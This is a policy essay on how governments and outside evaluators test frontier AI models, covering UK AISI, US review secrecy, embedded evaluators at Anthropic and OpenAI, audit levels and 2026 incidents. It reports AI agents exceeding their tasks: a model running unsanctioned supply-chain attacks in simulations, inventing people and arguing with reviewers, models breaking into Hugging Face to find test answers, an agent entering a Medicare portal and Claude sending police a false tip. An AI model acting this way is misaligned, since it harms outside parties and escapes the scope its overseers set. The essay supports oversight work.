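According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must remain secret because national security tests may contain classified information. This argument is convincing for the test itself, since a task might involve a real flaw that the government has not yet repaired, or reveal what its own hackers can do. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, which would make its score meaningless. Even the threshold has some value to an adversary, because it suggests what level of attack American networks can't yet withstand.

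A company may also speak more freely if it knows competitors won't read its answers. Since participation is voluntary, officials who disclosed too much could lose access to models they need to see.

None of this justifies hiding the whole framework. The number of days allowed for a review, the names of participating companies and the qualifications of a trusted partner would be of little use to a hacker. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust officials who have used regulatory power to play companies off against one another. That accusation comes from one side in a lawsuit, but the argument for openness doesn't depend on it, because honest officials also make mistakes and outsiders can't point out mistakes in rules they can't read.

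The complaint in the lawsuit cites OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July as an example. OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed accounts of it within about six weeks, but the people now working on defences can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same behaviour. They may be duplicating the government's work, or both may be overlooking the same danger.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, says oversight of AI belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". But CAISI is a civilian agency and has stopped publishing, so civilian control doesn't guarantee openness. Disclosure rules probably matter more than which agency applies them.

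The White House could publish the framework with any sensitive passages removed and still keep the benchmark and threshold classified. After each release, it could disclose whether the government reviewed the model, for how many days, and whether the review finished before the launch. The intelligence committees in Congress, which already oversee the NSA, could examine the classified part. CAISI could go back to publishing results as it did for Kimi K3, with scores and margins of error but no working attacks.

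## Who tests models across borders?

CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so most of what the public learns about government testing of frontier models now comes from Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests American models, often before release, and Chinese models that anyone can use. It has no legal power to demand access to a model. The main international bodies in this field don't have that power either, and most don't test models.

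### A laboratory without legal powers

The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a regulator. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government argued that companies' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can run national security tests because these require very sensitive knowledge.

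Developers take part voluntarily. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Parliament can question ministers about the institute, but the institute can't make a company delay a launch.

According to Associated Press figures, UK AISI has roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's budget. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says it also has more capacity overall. This gives companies a practical reason to cooperate, since they get skilled help finding their models' flaws.

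UK AISI gets much more access to models than a customer does. Its *Incident Report* on a cyber test that went wrong in July explains that the institute tests models with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American testers deep access to their systems in 2025. Testers who can see how a filter works should find its weaknesses faster than testers who can only send it requests.

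UK AISI publishes many of its results, some with full technical reports, and has released parts of its testing software. But it decides what to publish and when. For example, it spent much of 2025 measuring how far open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking, and didn't publish its first analysis of the gap until July 2026.

### What the testers found in GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack outside systems when its only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Several developers' models had recently done this to real targets, so the testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). They ran the tests with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off.

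Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. The model typically chose an outside project, wrote the code and invented people to submit it. In some runs it argued against security reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed such an attack in 6.3 percent of runs.

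The testers then took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs (52 percent) to 4 in 49 (8 percent). The 95 percent confidence intervals, about 39 to 65 percent and 3 to 19 percent, don't overlap, so the clearer instruction almost certainly helped. The model may have detected that it was in a simulation, which UK AISI said could explain some of its behaviour.

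OpenAI had published more reassuring results on the day of the release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The OpenAI and British findings can both be true, because a model may behave well in ordinary programming and badly in a hacking exercise. But customers had to wait 25 days for the British results.

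It is hard to tell what OpenAI changed because of the test. The company said it had strengthened its protections against harmful hacking and would monitor all outside use of the model with tools for signs of misbehaviour. It also said that outside testers had looked for ways round the safeguards and that fixes had followed, but it did not credit any change to UK AISI. A short public reply to each of the institute's findings would let people check whether the testing makes models safer.

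The supply-chain test measured what the model chose to do, but UK AISI has also measured how well the model can hack when told to. It did this with Zero Energy, a practice network it built to be harder than The Last Ones, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

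GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at a UK AISI cyber range, according to *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026). Even with so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate starts at about 76 percent. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These results cover only OpenAI's models, although UK AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

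### The White House asks to go first

The voluntary system was still working for Britain in June. Quartz noted that UK AISI tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 before Anthropic launched them, only days before the US export directive that led Anthropic to shut them down.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, the Financial Times reported, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic did not explain the decision, though its announcement said that only US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The British government avoided criticising the company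 and noted that UK AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also still waiting for access to Mythos 5.1 when it began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior administration official's explanation: "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy". The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

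Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but neither company would comment. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately confirmed this. Butcher called the outcome a big win for Britain, but reported that its government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

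### What is a foreign government's access worth?

The American request had some merit, since hospitals and power companies benefit from time to repair flaws before a new model is widely available. But testing at a government laboratory gives very few people access to the model. The two countries also rely on much of the same software, so flaws found by British testers could help American hospitals protect their own systems.

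If a government asks to test a model first, it may end up being the only one to test it before launch. Suppose Larkfield plans to launch a model on 1 July and gives the US government the full 30 days from 1 June. If British testers have to wait for the Americans to finish, they can't start until launch day. Larkfield could delay the launch for them, but it would lose sales and no law would require it to.

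Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. British law could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain. That would probably give testers better access to models on general sale, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The US government could also use its export powers to stop a company from handing over a model, just as it cut off foreign users in June. The company might then have to leave the British market, and Britain would still not have tested the model.

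Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". This seems too pessimistic, because the White House reportedly changed its mind within three weeks and UK AISI has since published tests of a newer OpenAI model. But Britain can't plan around access that depends on the goodwill of both a company and that company's government. Disputes over other issues can also affect that goodwill. For example, Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get models earlier if it regulated online speech less.

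The request was also bad for Americans who want to know what these models can do. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had reportedly helped stop CAISI's public reports, and his office was now asking companies to withhold models from the foreign testers who still published their own reports.

### Networks, panels and reports

UK AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Other members include government bodies from the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Members have tested AI agents together, and in February 2026 they published their points of agreement on automated evaluations. Joint testing is useful because laboratories differ in how well they elicit a model's abilities. However, the network can obtain only the models that its members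 can obtain themselves. Membership also did not protect Britain from another member's request in September.

Britain also works with individual countries. In May 2026 it agreed to cooperate more closely with Australia, as DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) describes, and in June it issued a joint statement with Germany. These partners can share methods and staff time, but companies in the United States and China control most frontier models.

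The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI review existing evidence and do not test models. The UN General Assembly set the panel's terms in August 2025, and the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, just before the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Such reviews are most useful to governments that have no testers of their own. However, the reviews lack any evidence that developers have not made public, and they go out of date quickly. Nine weeks after the panel's report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking.

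| Body | Does it test models? | What does it depend on? | Can it demand a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes | Developers' consent, or weights that anyone can download | No |
| The international network | Its members do, sometimes jointly | The access each member has at home | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Existing research and disclosures | No |
| UN scientific panel | No | Existing research and disclosures | No |

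Unlike these bodies, the EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers that sell models in Europe.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai, China, to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include promoting safe AI. In a statement, the chair of the conference held at the same time called for technical monitoring, early warnings and international crisis management. It is too early to tell whether the organisation will do any of this work itself.

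### Comparing 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, with contributors from universities, companies and institutes in several countries. The team used public information up to 31 August 2026 to grade each country on 22 indicators in six areas. Grades ran from S, the highest, through A to D, and the team treated an S or an A as evidence of "relatively stable" arrangements.

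The countries did best on institutions and organisation. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half had them for laws and policies. They were weaker on technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 40 percent had stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only five countries, about a fifth, had them for controlling how models are deployed. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and a similar share had settled who is responsible for what.

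Independent verification did somewhat better, at over 40 percent, which means at least ten countries have stable arrangements for checking compliance. These arrangements don't have to include testing frontier models, which few governments can do. The indicators cover many kinds of arrangement, and a country can have a sound system for auditing AI in banks without ever having access to an unreleased model. The assessment also relies on sources such as official announcements and companies' own descriptions of their models, which can confirm that a body or a test exists but usually provide much less information about how well it works.

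The percentages give every country equal weight, although most of them have no leading frontier developer. If Ethiopia set up an excellent testing laboratory, the average would rise, but the laboratory would still need a foreign company's consent to test a model before release. What the American and Chinese governments can find out and do matters most for capability monitoring, and an average over 24 countries doesn't show that. Qiao and colleagues warn against reading their assessment as a ranking.

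International cooperation can also be weaker than formal arrangements suggest. More than half of the countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation methods, but fewer than 30 percent had them for sharing information about risks across borders or practising a joint response. Those would probably be more useful in an emergency than attending meetings. And the day after the data cutoff, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

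### What China has promised and tested

Chinese developers have made promises at home as well as in Seoul. An industry alliance got companies to sign an Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitment, and companies such as Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud have published papers on securing AI systems. The state has issued rules on generative AI services, on labelling AI-generated content and on chatbots that imitate people, and in May 2026 it issued guidance on AI agents. The rules on services protect people who use AI in China, but they do little to protect a hospital abroad if a criminal downloads a Chinese model and uses it on a private computer to attack the hospital.

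Chinese research bodies are building testing tools. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance maintains a set of safety tests called ForesightSafety Bench, and Zeng Yi of the institute co-led the 24-country assessment. In July 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published the second version of a framework for managing frontier risks. But some of the most detailed public evidence on how well Chinese models can hack comes from abroad, including the joint British and American test of Kimi K3.

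For severe and irreversible risks, Qiao and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax are among the contributors, but the assessment does not represent any institution's position, so it does not commit those companies to the recommendations. MiniMax had still not published its Seoul framework by December 2025. The recommendations do suggest that Chinese and Western experts largely agree on what developers should do, which would help if their governments ever negotiated joint tests.

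### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers can examine one without permission. UK AISI and CAISI both do this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones.

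On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the practice network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so open models seem to be catching up. The testers consider the practice network weaker evidence because they have fewer such networks than short tasks. They also did little to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

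Open models can be very cheap to run. A full-length attempt at the practice network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For $850, an attacker could make ten attempts with the Claude model or about 700 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek V4-Pro got much less far than Claude Opus 4.5, and extra attempts would not help if it got stuck at the same step every time. But they would help a lot if a model succeeded even once in a hundred attempts.

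Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers overcame its refusals by asking again a few times. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away or add new skills, so a test of the original may understate what a modified copy can do. Almost no one is responsible for tracking those copies. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30 percent of countries had stable arrangements in the area that includes open-source AI.

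Tests of an open model are most useful before the weights are published. The first British and American test results for Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights, though this timing was apparently mostly chance. If the testers had found something alarming, Moonshot could still have held the weights back. A developer could routinely allow time for testing by offering each new model only as an online service for a month and promising to read the testers' results before publishing the weights.

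If the gap of four to seven months held, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. UK AISI cautions that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026. Network defenders would be safer assuming that open models will.

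## What may outside evaluators see and publish?

Outside evaluators, organisations independent of both the developer and the government, can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows. Until recently that mostly meant testing a model shortly before release. OpenAI, for instance, has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies, where they can also study training records, internal tests and some unreleased models. Both companies kept some control over what the evaluators may tell the public.

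### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Both companies then signed the Accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, was starting work on these terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

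| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators see | Six METR staff use internal tools, on company equipment | Selected models, training data, tests and monitoring records, depending on the assessor |
| Scope | Amodei's pledge covers safety practices, incidents, finished models and training | OpenAI agrees a topic with each assessor and decides on requests for more access |
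| Money | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions and delays, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| How it ends | The pledge has no end date, but Anthropic could withdraw the access | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months; a follow-up needs OpenAI's agreement |

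Anthropic offers more generous terms, but only to METR. It also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. The public may therefore learn less about Anthropic's biological weapons tests than about the subjects METR examines.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and may choose its own priorities within it. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice if they did. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its part looks much like contract work. These first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards.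 They may reveal a lot about whether a model would misuse its abilities, but they don't mainly test how well it can hack or help make a weapon.

The pilots cover models that OpenAI uses internally, which government testers often see late or not at all. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce may publish results only on released models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its users, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Other companies using similar training methods would not learn of the finding from Transluce.

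Apollo faces a different restriction. According to Mowshowitz, it can't publish anything it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Larkfield, an engineer might tell an evaluator that the hacking filter doesn't cover business customers. The evaluator could publish this after testing a business account. If the engineer instead said that the executives had known for a month, the evaluator might have no way to test the claim and would need the company to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to attest to something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

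Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilots much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's warning that the limits might prevent it from reaching an answer. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but considers Altman's promise unmet. That seems right, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

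### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed public result of such access so far is METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment is directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company later said it had met.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to that of two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

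METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

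That interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index did understate the earlier models, part of the apparent speed-up came from a starting point that was set too low.

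METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI, and guessed about 80 percent. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, then on a simple reading AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. But METR thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

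METR could not check many things. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and most of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research. About nine of the eleven weeks fell before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so a later assessment will be a better test of the new terms.

Readers can check even less, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and did so heavily. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know which kinds of evidence are missing, but can't judge whether METR chose the right interpretation.

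Even so, METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without an outsider who had read both versions, the public would probably not have learned of the difference until Anthropic amended its prospectus, if then.

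Evaluators can also disagree with a company's argument while accepting its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests of the model. It found the report's evidence inadequate because the survey of Anthropic's staff was small, its questions were too coarse, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

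Publishing such criticism used to require Anthropic's consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. The reviewers saw only the internal report. To its credit, Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But published reviews can't show how often companies use a veto, because vetoed reviews never appear. Giving up the veto was one of the most valuable changes Anthropic made in October.

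### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Evaluators also learn from the people who work on a model, but those conversations can be risky for staff, as a case at OpenAI shows. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

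The researchers responded in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and Chan (2026) describes the letter in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had blamed his firing on the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

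OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the conduct a breach of trust but did not say which information the researchers had mishandled.

Both sides could be partly right. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and OpenAI may still have had a rule about what he could send and how. AI companies need such rules because details of their training methods or security could help a competitor or a thief. But OpenAI investigated the case, judged it and imposed the punishment itself. Outsiders can't tell whether dismissal was proportionate without knowing which rule the researchers broke.

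The researchers fear that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement within the company. The messages may also have made staff less candid with evaluators, since an OpenAI engineer who gets a question from METR now has a good reason to ask a lawyer before answering. OpenAI could make staff less wary by publishing a rule on what they may tell an embedded assessor, and by letting someone outside management decide whether an employee broke it.

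### What could a full audit establish?

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. An auditor with secure access to confidential information would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including internal deployment and how executives make decisions. Its conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, as they might with a new model release.

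Auditors would also state how much confidence a reader should have in the result. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, an auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system, while at the higher levels the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company.

Larkfield's hacking filter shows what this would mean in practice:

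- **AAL-1**, the best of current practice in January 2026, might support the conclusion that the filter works on the version Larkfield supplied, if Larkfield's description of it is accurate.
- **AAL-2** involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. The auditor could check which customers the filter covers, find that business accounts have none, and ask why the board heard nothing.
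- **AAL-3** would let an auditor take still less on trust and reach conclusions about Larkfield's systems and procedures as a whole. A sufficiently elaborate deception might still succeed.
- **AAL-4** would let an auditor rule out any deception large enough to matter, such as false records or a hidden model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently promise that a developer is hiding nothing important. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including confidential data and staff interviews, but it examined one subject rather than the company's risks as a whole.

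Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits. But Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, raises one of the more serious doubts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk that people lose control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too vague to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control. Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, investigating open questions and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other researchers could then check an evaluator's reasoning, and companies would gain less from choosing a friendly evaluator.

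Cotra is persuasive about loss of control, but much of an audit is simpler. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons advice were off for contractors for 11 months, and checking whether a filter is on requires no new science. Auditors could start with checks like this while researchers work out how to measure the rest. Publishing the evidence may be harder. Cotra wrote in September that a careful reader of METR's Hugging Face report could interpret it about as well as its authors. No reader could do this with the assessment of Anthropic that METR published six weeks later.

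### Can evaluators be independent of the companies?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed the social ties, and has also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

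Gyges wrote before METR published its November assessment, which criticised Anthropic's public wording and suggested that the company might already have crossed a threshold. A captive evaluator would have been unlikely to do that. But the objection about revocable access still stands, because an evaluator that hopes to return next year has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it never does.

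Developers, or developers and insurers together, could pay into a common fund that chose and paid the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. METR and Transluce already refuse payment for their embedded work, so a fund would matter more for commercial auditors and for nonprofits that need to grow. Half a person-year is very little for a question as large as how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. A fund would help with money, but it would not give evaluators access if each company could still decide whom to admit.

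Joint exercises may do more to encourage access, because a company that refuses is conspicuous when several rivals take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Licensing would address the choice of evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", using government-approved standards, could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. At present OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who joins its pilot. It has good reason to screen them for security, but it could use the same power to keep out a known critic. A licensing body could do the screening instead. Strict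 rules on social ties would be harder to apply, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked or lived with the people who build them. It would be more practical to require evaluators to disclose their ties and to keep anyone with a close one off the audit in question.

Of these remedies, only a legal right of access would stop a company from withdrawing its invitation to evaluators. The right would need strong security and limits on who could use it, since each additional person with access to a model's weights or training methods could leak them. It would also need a rule on publication, because in November METR had seen the important evidence but redactions kept it from the public. A regulator or independent referee could read the full text and decide whether each redaction protected a real secret. OpenAI's assessors can already take disputes to the Safety and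 Security Committee, which is independent of the managers but is part of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI.

Both employees and evaluators need protection from retaliation. Whistleblower laws may help employees who report a danger, but they are less obviously useful to someone like Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI was about ordinary communication with an evaluator. For researchers and auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect good-faith work that follows established practice. A safe harbour could prevent a lawsuit, but a company could still punish an unwelcome report by not inviting the evaluator back.

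Evaluators can make that kind of punishment more visible by publishing what they asked for and what the company refused. Transluce has promised to do this and to explain how each refusal affected its conclusions. Its six weeks of access began in early December and should end around mid-January 2027.

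## Who was told when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems, mostly while the companies were testing how well the models could hack. Neither company intended this. It usually took months for someone to notice what the models had done and tell the people affected. Most of the cases came to light before the companies signed the Accord.

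The table covers seven cases. Each delay runs from the day the event began, and the Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Case | Date | Who noticed | Affected party learned | Government learned | Public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July (5 days); OpenAI, 19–20 July | Of OpenAI's role, 20 July (9 days) | No date in OpenAI's timeline | Of OpenAI's role, 21 July (10 days) | OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the main model |
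| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | Prime minister's office, 19 September (92 days) | By 24 September (97 days) | Apology, task force, government review |
| Three Claude intrusions | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July (three to four months for the earliest) | From 27 July | No date in Anthropic's report | 30 July | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests; METR began an investigation |
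| Fourth Claude intrusion | January | Anthropic, August (six to eight months) | By 9 September | No date in Anthropic's report | 9 September | METR's investigation covers it too |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, more than two months later | 7 October (81 days) | The police were the affected party | 9 October (83 days) | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

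*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Meta admitted its models had also entered real systems during pre-release tests. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases have the fullest timelines, so they best show who learned what and when.

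### Hugging Face noticed first

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could exploit software flaws. The models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert prompted OpenAI staff to investigate unusual activity in their own systems, which they traced to the models. On 20 July, they connected this activity to the breach and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection public the next day.

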